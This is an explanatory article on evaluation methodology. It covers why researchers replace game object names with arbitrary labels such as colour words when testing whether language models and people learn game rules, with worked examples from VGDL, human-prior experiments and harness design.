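# Replacing object names with arbitrary labels when testing whether AI models learn a game

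## Why success in a game need not show learning

Researchers test AI models on small video games to see whether they can learn rules they have not been told. Ordinary object names reveal much of what the model is supposed to discover, so replacing them with arbitrary labels serves as a control. If the game's code calls an object "key", the model might instead see "ORANGE", a single letter, or a nonsense string. The game itself does not change. The name in the code is the object's engine identifier, and the substitute is its anonymised label.

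A game level might contain walls and four other objects: an avatar (the figure the player moves), a key, a door and a creature that moves at random. Touching the creature kills the avatar. The avatar wins the level by going through the door, which it can do only after picking up the key. Anybody who has played a few video games could guess most of this from the objects' names. If the same four objects are listed as DARKBLUE, ORANGE, GREEN and GOLD, their positions and the results of collisions stay the same, but a player can no longer tell from the list which object it controls, which one is deadly, or that ORANGE has to come before GREEN.

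A player can win by recalling what keys and doors do in games and acting on that from the first move, or by working out the rules from what happens when objects touch. The number of wins doesn't show which method the player used.

The colour labels come from a real run. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people on coloured games and prints extracts from the reasoning of one model, DeepSeek V3.2, on a level like this one. The instructions gave the model only the available moves and the format for a reply. Most of its first 12,115 characters of reasoning were about which object, if any, it controlled. It tried "up", found DARKBLUE one square higher in the next listing, and concluded that it was DARKBLUE. It then planned to visit GREEN before ORANGE, because GREEN was nearer. It won at step 33, when DARKBLUE moved onto GREEN with ORANGE in its inventory.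 Only after winning, the model wrote that the goal was probably to pick up ORANGE and take it to GREEN.

A model given the words "key" and "door" would presumably have gone to the key first. An observer would have seen only a slight difference. Ignoring walls, going from that starting position to the key and then the door takes 27 moves, while going to the door, the key and back to the door takes 31.

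Learning without such recall is slower, as a program called EMPA shows. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, which learns games by forming explicit hypotheses about their rules. EMPA is told which object is the avatar, which objects are walls, and what kinds of rule a game can contain, but it starts by treating every combination of those rules as equally likely. In a key-and-door game, it took several dozen steps to learn that walls block movement and that the roaming spiders kill the avatar. After a few hundred steps it had picked up the key. It then began testing everything again, because carrying the key might have let the avatar walk through walls or survive the spiders. After another hundred steps or so, it had found that the key changed only the effect of touching the door,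 which now won the level.

### What a language model brings to a game

A language model is a program that continues text, trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the many billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights come to encode regularities that help with prediction, including what keys do in games. Griddly's *Zelda*, a documentation page for a software library of grid games, summarizes a version of this game as "Pick up keys to reach doors and avoid enemies". Tuts+'s *How to Code Doors and Locks*, a tutorial for game programmers, calls locks that require keys "the perfect way to control the flow of play". A model could learn this convention without training on either page, because it is common in writing about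 games.

How much a model can call up from a name alone is a separate question, and Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026), in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, offer some evidence on it. They gave models short records of play from nine public games and asked which game each record came from. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered correctly about 80% of the time when it had expert descriptions of the games to compare with the record. When it had to write the descriptions itself, with nothing to go on but each game's name, it managed roughly 45%. Jiwatode and colleagues read the drop as a sign that the model has no complete or robust knowledge of these games' rules, which seems right. But guessing among nine games would give about 11%, so the names were worth a good deal even to a small model. (These were names of whole games; the names of objects inside a game are a further source of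 help.)

Most of the models in recent game studies are reasoning models, which are language models with additional training that leads them to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. This training typically uses mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The DeepSeek extracts above come from such a chain of reasoning.

A model of this kind cannot press buttons, so researchers write a harness, which is software that connects it to the game. The harness describes the current position in text, reads a move from the model's reply, carries it out, and adds the result to a running record that the model receives at the next turn. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so if it plays better on its tenth attempt than on its first, and luck is not the reason, the improvement has to come from something in that record. Learning from the input without any change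 to the weights is called in-context learning. In deep reinforcement learning, the older method of training a neural network on a game, the weights change as the network plays, usually over many thousands of moves.

A model whose weights stay fixed during a game still brings knowledge from its training, however. Csaba and colleagues write that in their reasoning models "all task-relevant knowledge is constructed in-context", from the instructions and from what the model observes. Taken literally, that is too strong, and they acknowledge in their discussion that the models keep general expectations from training data that the researchers could not control for. The model can read in the record that it died on a certain square, but its weights shape how it interprets that, and they already contained the convention about keys and doors before the game began.

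### Rules that do not depend on names

A researcher can remove the object names without changing the game because of how the game's rules are stored. Many of the games in this literature are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). Schaul introduced a working version in 2013, in *A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*, so that researchers could quickly produce many different games and test general-purpose learning programs on them. The largest collection, the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), held 140 single-player games by July 2019, according to Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*.

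Schaul's own example is a key-and-door game. Without the sword that his avatar carries, and with a few names changed, it comes down to this:

```
SpriteSet
  avatar    > MovingAvatar
    nokey   >
    withkey >
  key       > Immovable
  door      > Immovable
  enemy     > RandomNPC

InteractionSet
  avatar  enemy    > killSprite
  avatar  wall     > stepBack
  key     avatar   > killSprite
  nokey   key      > transformTo stype=withkey
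  nokey   door     > stepBack
  door    withkey  > killSprite

TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=door    win=True
  SpriteCounter stype=avatar  win=False
```

The first block lists the object types. Each arrow has a name on its left and a class of behaviour that the game engine can run on its right. For example, a RandomNPC wanders and an Immovable object does not move. The avatar has two subtypes, one without the key and one with it.

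The second block holds the collision rules. Each line names two object types and the effect their collision has on the first. An avatar disappears if it touches the enemy, and returns to its previous position if it walks into a wall or tries the door without the key. When the avatar reaches the key, the key vanishes and the avatar changes into the subtype that has it. The door then vanishes when the avatar touches it. The last block sets the win and loss conditions. The player wins when no door is left on the grid and loses when no avatar is left. A complete game also needs a map of starting positions and a list that matches the characters in the map to object types.

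Key and door belong to the same class here. Schaul points out that in his version the two "differ only by their color and how they interact". What makes the key a key is its place in the collision rules, and the word "key" contributes nothing. His paper calls such names arbitrary identifiers, which the game's designer chooses. The grammar itself fixes only three: "avatar", "wall" and "EOS", the edge of the screen. A designer can swap the rest, and the collision rules (leaving out the one for walls) then look like this:

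```
  avatar      GOLD        > killSprite
  ORANGE      avatar      > killSprite
  DARKBLUE_1  ORANGE      > transformTo stype=DARKBLUE_2
  DARKBLUE_1  GREEN       > stepBack
  GREEN       DARKBLUE_2  > killSprite
```

The engine runs the same game if each name gets one label throughout the file and no two names share a label. Given the same moves and the same random numbers for the wandering creature, both versions pass through matching positions to the same result. The three built-in names can also be hidden from the player, who never sees the file, because the harness can show the avatar as DARKBLUE regardless of its name in the code.

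Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn (2026), in *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models*, make the same point visible in another way, though it is not their aim. They translate VGDL games line by line into equations that give the state of the game at one tick of its clock from the state at the tick before. In a game with a goal and no key, the rule that the goal disappears when the avatar reaches it becomes, in slightly simplified notation:

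```
alive_goal(t+1) = killSprite( alive_goal(t),
                              overlap(pos_goal(t), pos_avatar(t)),
                              alive_avatar(t) )
```

Whether the goal still exists at time t+1 depends on whether it existed at time t, whether its position overlapped with the avatar's, and whether the avatar was alive. The word "goal" is only a subscript that distinguishes one variable from another, so any other subscript would work as well.

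A player who sees only coloured squares, and not the game file, has a lot to find out. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible rule sets for a VGDL game with just five objects at more than 10^20. Even without names, a player will expect some rules more than others and won't search blindly. But a player who sees names such as "key" and "enemy" can rule out most of the possible rule sets before the first move.

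### The inference that renaming supports

If the labels carry no information about the rules, any genuine improvement over repeated play has to come from the play itself or from knowledge other than the names. The argument concerns improvement because a single win is weak evidence of learning. On a small grid, a player who bumps into everything will sometimes collect the key and reach the door by accident.

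Replacing object names with arbitrary labels removes only one source of information about the game. A model may still expect, from what it has read about games, that some objects on the grid are worth collecting and others will kill it. The instructions may also contain hints.

A guess based on an object's name can also be wrong. Later in the DeepSeek run, the avatar moved onto GOLD and died. The model's reasoning included the remark that an object called GOLD "might be a treasure", so a colour word had suggested the wrong rule.

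Winning by recall is good enough for someone who only wants a program that plays well, but not for researchers who want to treat the score as evidence of learning. Csaba and colleagues ask whether reasoning models can learn interactively, as people do in an unfamiliar game. Testing a model that already knew the rules from the object names would give them little evidence about that. Tsividis and colleagues had the same concern about human players. They drew every object as a single-colour block to study learning apart from the meaning that an object's appearance conveys, and they shuffled the colours between participants in case the colours themselves suggested something.

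In work on language models, the concern is that a model may rely on what it learned in training. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can discover tools, assigns new labels in every episode "to suppress pretraining priors", the expectations a model formed in training. *TextAtari* (2025), which turns Atari games into text, includes an "Obscured" version of its instructions. The gap between a model's scores with the ordinary and obscured wording measures how much the model depends on familiar game terms.

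Jiwatode and colleagues' study of play records gives two more practical reasons. The first is that a model that succeeds at a game may fail when the rules change. They cite work by Bateni and colleagues in which models did well on known games but failed on variations of the rules, and they conclude that a test has to separate reasoning about causes from "simply retrieving memorized rules". In the key-and-door game, a designer could edit one line so that the key kills whoever touches it. A model that relied on recall would still go to the key, perhaps more than once, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier wins. The second reason is contamination. GVGAI is a public benchmark, so a model may succeed because its training data included the test. Renaming objects only partly solves this, since a model might recognize a game by its layout.

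The role of memory is easy to exaggerate, however. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that strong models were still fairly good at predicting the course of a game several moves ahead when meaningless terms replaced the familiar words in its rules. They evidently did not need to remember similar games. But those models were given the rules, and working out the consequences of a stated rule is a different task from discovering the rule through play.

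## What an object's name tells a player before the first move

A player who reads "key" next to an object has seen no more of the game than a player who reads ORANGE, but the two already believe different things about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difference measurable. Colas and colleagues use the rule in a program that learns games partly from its own play and partly from advice in plain language:

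```
P(T | E, L)  ∝  P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)
```

T is a theory, meaning one complete set of rules that the game might have. P(T) is how probable the player initially thought those rules were. P(E | T) is how probable the events of play so far would be under those rules, and P(L | T) is how likely somebody who believed in those rules would be to write the message L. The sign ∝ means the player multiplies the three numbers for each theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the message is "avoid yellow at all cost!", theories in which yellow kills the avatar gain probability, because people who believe such a theory are more likely to write that sentence.

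An object's name can take the place of L. Designers often call an object that opens a door "key" and rarely call it "spider", so the name "key" raises the probability of every theory in which the object opens something. Before the first move, players have seen no events, so any difference between two players' beliefs comes from their starting expectations and the names. If the harness draws a label at random, P(L | T) is the same for every theory and cancels in the rescaling, so the label does not change a player's beliefs.

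### Three objects, six possibilities

Suppose a level holds one key, one door and one deadly creature that stands still. The player knows this, and knows that going through the door with the key wins the level. After a death, the player starts again and remembers what happened. The objects appear as ORANGE, GREEN and GOLD. These labels can be matched to the key, door and creature in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and without the objects' names, each has a probability of one in six.

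Bits measure how much the player still has to learn. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a player who gives the true rules a probability of p has −log2 p bits to learn. With colours, p is 1/6, so the player has log2 6, or about 2.58, bits to learn. With truthful names that the player fully trusts, p is 1 and the player has nothing left to learn.

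A player can get the missing bits quickly by touching objects. The first touch has three possible results: the avatar dies, the object vanishes because it was the key, or the avatar stops because the object was the door. Each result leaves two possibilities for the other objects, and touching either one identifies both. The first touch gives log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the second gives 1 bit.

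Those touches are risky. A player with truthful names wins on the first attempt, but a player without them has a one in three chance of dying on the first touch. If that player picks an order at random, the chance of going to the key and then the door is one in six. A player who keeps trying untested objects will die once before winning unless the creature comes last, so the chance of a death is two in three.

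Real games leave far more to learn. Colas and colleagues count more than 10^20 possible rule sets for five objects. If all were equally probable, a player would need over 66 bits of information to identify the right one. Names such as "key" and "enemy" wouldn't supply all of that information. For instance, they wouldn't reveal whether one key opens two doors.

The same arithmetic applies when the names are wrong. Suppose a player gives a 90% probability to the arrangement the names suggest and splits the other 10% evenly among the remaining five. If the names are truthful, the player has about 0.15 bits to learn. If the names have been shuffled, the true arrangement started with a probability of only 2%, which leaves about 5.6 bits to learn, more than twice as many as with colours. If the creature is labelled "key", the player walks straight to it and is certain to die, whereas a player with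 colours would die one time in three. A player who trusted the names completely would be even worse off, because nothing that happens in the game can raise a probability that starts at zero.

### How people played when the pictures changed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps people. They built a browser game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to take a key and then reach a door. The player starts again after touching an angry pink creature, jumping on spikes or falling off the bottom. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its structure, its reward or the shortest route to the door. For each version, they recruited a separate group of 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told players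 to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them what counted as finishing.

The redrawn versions interfere with four kinds of prior knowledge about objects:

- Meaning, which the paper calls semantics, is knowledge of what familiar things do, for example that keys open doors and spikes hurt.
- Objecthood is the expectation that whatever stands out from the background is worth a visit.
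- Affordance is knowledge of what a surface allows, such as standing on a platform or climbing a ladder.
- Similarity is the expectation that things that look alike act alike.

These are the averages per player:

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders as uniform colour blocks (no meaning) | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
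| Pictures with reversed meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders (no affordance) | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently (no affordance or similarity) | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Colour blocks hidden among decoy blocks (no meaning or objecthood) | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All four masked | about 20 | about 40 | about nine times the original |

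The version with uniform colour blocks, which is the nearest equivalent to replacing names with anonymised labels, more than doubled playing time and more than tripled deaths. Only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door, whereas nearly everybody did with the original pictures. Players also spent a larger share of their playing time getting from the key to the door, so the slowdown was not uniform, and they had lost the information that the key comes first and the door second.

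With all four kinds of knowledge masked, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably covers only players who finished within the 30-minute limit, so it probably understates how hard this version was.

But meaningful pictures don't help in every game. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) blurred the birds, fish, crabs and clams in the Atari game *Frostbite* so that players could see only that something was there. Players averaged 356 points in their first episode with clear pictures and 417 with blurred ones, a difference well within chance. Both averages are imprecise, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the researchers' explanation is plausible: a bird could be food or a threat,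 and in *Frostbite* it pushes the player around, which nobody would guess from real birds. People who first read the game's original manual, which describes the objects and their roles, averaged 1,848 points.

By Bayes' rule, a picture or a name is evidence for the true rules only if it is more probable under them than under the alternatives. That depends on how closely the designer followed convention. Games about keys and doors follow it closely, so their names reveal a lot. *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a set of text games by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), is far from conventional, since a guardian's class and role determine the size or colour of the weapon that defeats it, and no reader could guess how. Replacing meaningful names with nonsense made little difference to language models in these games.

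### Learners without prior knowledge

Before the main study, Dubey and colleagues tested people and a computer program in a smaller experiment. The game showed a robot, ladders, fire, an angry pink creature and a princess, and it ended when the player reached the princess. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with new textures that hid what everything was, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program learned by deep reinforcement learning with added curiosity, so it sought out situations it could not yet predict. It needed about 4 million inputs for each version, which MIT Technology Review (2018) put at 37 hours of continuous play.

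The program did far worse than the people, but its performance did not drop when the pictures changed. Its neural network started untrained, so a drawing of a flame and a plain block were just two patterns of pixels to it. It could link either pattern with dying only after it had died there. If every flame is replaced by the same new pattern, the program faces the same problem as before. For such a learner, P(L | T) is flat whatever the label is, because it has no information about how designers choose their pictures.

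The researchers also used the program to check whether the redrawn games had slowed people simply because they were harder to see. They gave it redrawn versions of the small game, because it couldn't handle the larger one. Removing meaning, objecthood or affordance did not significantly change the number of steps it needed, but removing similarity nearly doubled it. They attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image and so treats similar shapes alike from the start. The averages come from five successful runs per version, too few to exclude small effects. Still, if the redrawn pictures were merely harder to see, they should have slowed the program as well as the people.

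Text games give the same result with words. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained a network from scratch on twelve text adventures. They then replaced every description and command with a code computed from its text, so that "move rug" might become 0x3a04. People would probably find such a game unplayable. The network's average final score, as a share of the maximum, was 25% with the codes and 21% with the English, and it did worse with codes in only one game, *Zork I*. At each step it received a list of the commands that would work, and it practised each game for 100,000 steps on each of eight parallel copies, so it could memorise which codes led to points and did not need to understand the words.

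### Why language models should resemble the people

A language model has read about keys, doors and spiders before it starts the game, so in this respect it resembles the people in these experiments rather than the untrained networks. But the argument has a gap, because Dubey and colleagues changed pictures, while a language model usually receives words.

A thing's name can guide people's expectations more strongly than its appearance. Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, began by testing twenty university students. One item showed a flamingo and a bat, with a different fact about the heart of each, and then a blackbird drawn to look more like the bat. The captions called both the flamingo and the blackbird birds. Students were asked about the blackbird's heart, and across twenty such sets they chose the answer that matched the shared name 86% of the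 time. The items were natural kinds, such as animals and minerals, and Gelman and Markman note that man-made things may work differently. Keys and doors are man-made, but people know a lot about what they are for.

There is also evidence that language models share many human expectations and that these affect their reasoning. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models logical problems with the same form but different subject matter. One kind of problem asked whether an argument was valid. People often accept, for example, that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, and people are much less likely to accept the same argument when its conclusion is that some students are professors. The models, which included GPT-3.5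 and PaLM 2, showed the same bias and were more accurate when the logical answer was also the believable one. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found this bias in other types of logical inference.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to measure a model's expectations. In one task they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then picked a random age below the answer and asked again, and so on for twelve rounds. If the model combines each new age with its expectations as Bayes' rule prescribes, the influence of the starting age fades and the answers come to reflect those expectations. GPT-4's expectations about lifespans, coin flips and causes resembled those that earlier researchers had found in people using the same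 method, although Zhu and Griffiths could compare the results for coin flips and causes only by eye.

None of these tasks was a game, and today's reasoning models are much better at logic than GPT-3.5. But even a player that reasons perfectly can gain from a truthful name, because the name is evidence under Bayes' rule. A stronger model should, if anything, know more of the conventions. Only tests with and without names can establish how much its score depends on them.

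### Misleading names hurt more than missing ones

In the version with reversed meanings, Dubey and colleagues drew the creature as coins and the spikes as ice cream, so that deadly things looked attractive. The ladders became fire, the key became spikes and the door became an enemy. Players took 6.1 minutes, compared with 4.3 with colour blocks. Their mistaken ideas about the objects added 1.8 minutes, which is as long as the entire original game had taken.

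Wrong ideas about a tool have a similar effect outside games. In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz-Rubke, Olson and colleagues (2018) taught students the purpose of some tools, then gave them mechanical puzzles in which that purpose was useless. Knowing the purpose left students stuck on simple puzzles but did not contribute to their failures on harder ones. A misleading name may likewise do the most harm in an easy game, which the player would otherwise have solved quickly.

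Words affect language models in the same way, at least when the models are given the rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, the study described earlier in which models predicted the course of a game from its rules, replaced the familiar terms in several ways. Models did worst when the replacements were ordinary dictionary words. Among the disguised versions, they did best with random strings. This is probably because a real word has its own meaning, which may conflict with the rules.

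In the misleading condition, a player has to discover the rules and also give up false beliefs, so a low score there doesn't show how well the player would have learned with neutral labels.

Even an accurate idea of the goal can lower a player's score if it stops them from exploring. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

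People can also do better with almost no picture than with an unhelpful one. In *Human-level but not human-like*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues compared a game that showed players only their own position with one whose picture prevented them from using several kinds of prior knowledge. People solved the nearly blank game much faster.

### What colour blocks leave in place

Replacing objects with blocks of uniform colour removes their meaning but little other information. Players of the colour-block version could still see which things stood out from the background, and once one block had killed them, they could avoid others that looked the same. They could also find the ladders, because a red column joining two platforms is recognisable as a ladder from its position.

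Dubey and colleagues conclude that objecthood mattered most to their players and similarity second, ahead of meaning and affordance. They point out that infants acquire these kinds of knowledge in about the same order, starting with a basic notion of objects at around two months. The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the totals in the table suggest. The decoy version removed meaning as well as objecthood, so it should be compared with the version that used plain colour blocks, which players finished 3.4 minutes faster. Removing similarity added 2.9 minutes to the version without affordance. Removing affordance alone added 2.9 minutes, and removing meaning alone added 2.5. The four effects on time are fairly close, and removing similarity added the fewest deaths. The experiment does show that people kept a large advantage after losing the meaning of the pictures, since they finished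 the colour-block version in 4.3 minutes but needed about 20 when the other cues were gone too.

A harness that describes the game in text preserves much of this advantage. If it lists DARKBLUE, ORANGE, GREEN and GOLD with their positions, the model doesn't have to work out which parts of the screen are objects, because every entry is an object and none is a decoy. If two entries are both called GOLD, the model can reasonably expect them to behave alike. In a VGDL game they usually do, because the rules apply to types of object.

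Players also have some expectations that do not depend on the display. In *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, Pouncy and Gershman (2022) found that people learning video games favour some rules over others because of their content, in addition to any limits on the form a rule can take. Building these preferences into a game-learning program made it more human-like. Dubey and colleagues mention a few broader expectations that they did not test, such as that a game has a goal and that progress lies upwards and to the right.

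In the calculation with three objects, the player already knew that one was a key, one a door and one a killer, and only had to match these roles to the colours. A player who also had to discover that the game contained a key would have much more than 2.58 bits to learn.

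## How names are replaced, and which labels to use

Researchers can replace the names in the harness, since it writes all the text that a model reads about a game. The harness needs a table that pairs each object type with a label, and it has to use the table everywhere. In outline:

```
at the start of a run:
    types  = every object type the player may see in this game
    labels = a random draw from the label pool, one per type, no repeats
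    table  = types paired with labels

at every turn:
    read positions, inventory and outcome from the game engine
    replace each engine identifier with its label
    put the lines in an order that does not depend on the identifiers
    send the result as text, or draw it as coloured squares
    read the player's move, and turn any label in it back into an identifier
```

Csaba and colleagues use a formatter of this kind for VGDL games. It turns engine identifiers such as key1 and goal1 into colour words. Besides colours and grid positions, the model sees the score, the inventory and, when a new attempt begins, how the last one ended. With the starting positions from the DeepSeek run described earlier, and in a simplified layout, the replacement looks like this:

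```
BEFORE                       AFTER
avatar   at (6,9)            DARKBLUE   at (6,9)
goal1    at (8,2)            GREEN      at (8,2)
key1     at (17,4)           ORANGE     at (17,4)
inventory: empty             inventory: empty

(after the avatar reaches the key)
inventory: key1              inventory: ORANGE
```

Both columns give the same positions. Nothing in the right column marks DARKBLUE as the avatar, which is why the model spent so long working out what it controlled. A line such as "you are at (6,9)" would have identified the avatar.

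### One label per type, for as long as the player is learning

The table has one entry per object type, so two spiders of the same type share a label. If each spider had its own label, a player killed by one could not recognise the others as the same type, and the test would remove that information as well as the names.

Some objects change type during a game. In *Chase*, one of the games that Csaba and colleagues use, a bird becomes a carcass when the avatar catches it. If another bird then touches the carcass, it becomes a predator that hunts the avatar. The three types behave differently, so a player who saw one label for all of them would have a much harder game than a player who saw pictures. A sensible rule is for labels to distinguish whatever the ordinary display distinguishes, and nothing else. Later levels of *Chase* also add sheep and zombies, so the harness needs spare labels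 for types that the player hasn't met yet.

The table has to stay fixed within a run. A player who has learned that ORANGE opens GREEN can use this on the next level only if both labels still mean the same things. The games in this study have nine levels each, and later levels add rules without contradicting earlier ones. If the table changed at every level, what the player had learned about the labels would no longer apply, even though the earlier rules still held.

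The harness draws a new table when a new player starts, or when a model starts again with an empty record. *Lomekwi* does this in every episode, since each one is a fresh start. A label may have a meaning of its own, and without redrawing, that meaning would help or hinder every player in the same way. Redrawing also matters because researchers publish their transcripts. Csaba and colleagues are releasing more than 100,000 reasoning traces, and *Lomekwi* comes with its raw episode logs. If the key in a game were always ORANGE, a later model trained on such transcripts might already know what ORANGE does in that game.

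For people, the harness can draw the table as a picture, as Tsividis and colleagues did with their single-colour blocks. This limits how many types a game can have, because players must be able to tell the colours apart. (The researchers didn't ask participants whether they were colour-blind, but nobody reported any trouble.)

A neural network trained from scratch doesn't need words or colours in its input. Csaba and colleagues gave the deep reinforcement learning program in their comparison a separate grid of zeros and ones for each object type, with a one wherever an object of that type stood. Earlier researchers had given the program the coloured picture, so it had to learn to tell the colours apart as well as learn the rules.

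### Where names slip through

Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, left all the names in. They wanted to know whether small language models can find their way around a grid, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if the model knows what a key is. GVGAI stores a level as a grid of characters. Their harness looks up each character in the game's own list of object types and sends the model the corresponding word. One row of a maze reads:

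```
wall  nokey  wall  floor  key  floor  wall  floor  floor  wall
```

The word "nokey" is the game code's name for the avatar before it has picked up the key, so it reveals that there is a key and that the avatar doesn't have it yet. The prompt also includes a plain-language description of the game, which a language model wrote from the game's file. Together, the name and the description leave little to discover. Even so, the models, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, won only about 24% of their runs in the game with a key and an exit. Models that navigate badly will score badly whatever the objects are called, so a low score with anonymised labels is not necessarily caused by the labels.

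To anonymise this grid, a researcher would only have to swap the lookup list for a random one. But names can reach the player by many other routes:

- The inventory. A game engine may keep carried items in a separate list. If the harness translates the grid and forgets this list, the player sees ORANGE on the floor and then "key: 1" in its possession.
- Event messages. VGDL's effects have names such as killSprite and collectResource, and a log that prints them states the rule outright. Even "you picked up ORANGE" reveals that ORANGE is something to carry.
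- Action names. A move called "shoot" tells the player that it has a weapon, and suggests that there is something to use it on. In the *Zelda* game that DeepSeek played, one key swings a sword, but the model knows it only as "action".
- Error messages. If the player's moves name objects, the harness has to translate them back for the engine. A reply such as "there is no key here" then undoes the work.
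- The order of a list. A harness that prints objects in the order of the game file, or alphabetically by identifier, may put the avatar at the top every time.
- Numbers. An identifier such as door_7 may become k_7, with its number intact. If key 7 fits door 7, the player can match the two without trying them.
- Tool descriptions. A model that can call other programs reads a short text about each one, and a neutral name is useless if the text explains what the program does.
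- File names and titles. A model that can browse the folder where the game runs may find a file called zelda_level_1.

The DeepSeek extracts show how hard it is to spot a leak through list order. According to the model's first turn, the objects are listed as DARKBLUE, GREEN, ORANGE. This order is alphabetical, and it would reveal nothing if the harness had sorted by label. But the engine identifiers these labels replace, "avatar", "goal1" and "key1", are also in alphabetical order, so sorting by identifier would produce the same list.

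*Lomekwi* handles tool descriptions well but its own setting less well. One of its two tests gives the model a long-division problem and 4 to 20 tools, one of which returns the answer. The tools have names such as tool_k, take no input, and all have the description "An available operation. Calling it may or may not help." The model can find out what a tool does only by calling it.

The other test is a game with nine to eleven locked doors. Examining a door produces a key to a randomly chosen door and a shard of one of several kinds. Combining the right two kinds of shard builds a machine, which supplies the key to any door the player uses it on. The harness relabels doors, keys, shards and machine. Yet the opening message describes "a sealed vault" with "locked doors" and then lists the doors' new labels, so the player knows which objects are doors. The list of moves also includes combining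 two objects, so the player knows from the start that this is possible. This does little harm to the study's main measurement, which is whether the model builds the machine once it holds the right shards, because the messages don't reveal that a machine exists or which shards make it. But the researchers could not have used the same prompt to test whether a model can discover what a door is for.

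Before a study begins, researchers can search a full transcript for the engine identifiers and their everyday synonyms. This finds stray words but misses leaks through order or numbers. Researchers can also show a model the first observation under many random label tables and ask which label is the avatar, which is the key and so on. The model will get some right from positions alone, since an object that lines the edge of the grid is probably a wall. If it does better than the positions allow, something else is leaking information about what the labels stand for.

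### Scrambled words and coloured squares

Researchers were disguising the vocabulary of games well before language models could play them. In General Game Playing, a program receives the complete rules of an unfamiliar game, written in a logical language, and has to play without human help. The first competition was held in 2005 at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player* (Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone, 2006), which describes one of the entries, reports that the competition scrambled the words in the rules "to prevent the use of lexical clues". Otherwise, a programmer could have written a program that looked for words such as "board" or "piece".

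Their program looked for patterns that survive the scrambling. The rules of a small chess game might include the first line below, where "succ" means that the second number follows the first. In a competition, the program might receive something like the second line:

```
(succ 1 2)        (succ 2 3)        ...
(tcsh pico cpio)  (tcsh cpio grep)  ...
```

Scrambling removes what the words mean to a reader but keeps everything the rules specify about them. The last word of each fact is still the middle word of the next, so the items form a chain that the program could use as a number line. It could then work out that one step of the game comes after another, or how far apart two pieces are.

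A second example in the same paper shows how a careless choice of labels can put some meaning back. The columns of the board, a to d, have become letters linked like this:

```
(quiet q w)  (quiet w e)  (quiet e r)  (quiet r t)
```

These letters run along the top row of an English keyboard. A program from 2005 that ignored the words could not use that pattern, but a language model would probably recognise it and infer that the items have an order before following the chain.

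Players in that competition had the rules, so the scrambling tested whether they could reason without familiar words. Colour-only display serves a different purpose in VGDL research, where the player has to discover the rules. Tsividis and colleagues used it for 90 games and 300 people, and their programs played in the same mode. Csaba and colleagues take their human data from a brain-scanning experiment that also used coloured squares, with abstract symbols added. For language models, they replaced the squares with the names of colours, so a person sees a yellowish square where the model reads the word GOLD.

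### Colour words have meanings too

People hoard gold, and many games have players collect it. At step 71 of its run, just after a wandering creature labelled GOLD had killed the avatar, DeepSeek wrote that GOLD "might be a treasure". It had first written that GOLD was dangerous. After the treasure remark, it added that GOLD had still been fatal and correctly suggested that it might be a moving enemy.

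The published extract omits the model's reasoning before the move, so readers can't tell whether the model moved the avatar to GOLD because of the word or the creature was just in the way. The model dropped the idea of treasure as soon as the facts contradicted it, but it had clearly read the label as a meaningful word and had to reconcile that meaning with what happened.

The key in that game was labelled ORANGE, which is also a fruit. A researcher could avoid colour words that also name objects, for example by using YELLOW instead of GOLD. But words that name only a colour also have associations. *Constructing Parallel Multidimensional Chromatic Lexicons for Corpus-Assisted Analysis of Russian and English* (2026) notes that earlier studies have linked red with anger and danger, as well as with happiness and love. A player who reads RED might therefore expect something deadly or something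 worth picking up.

Language models have learned many of these associations from text. Mukherjee (2024), in *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations*, had GPT-4 rate how strongly concepts go with each of 71 colours. Its ratings correlated with people's about as well as ratings from the best image-based methods did. Its performance varied with how specific a concept's colours are.

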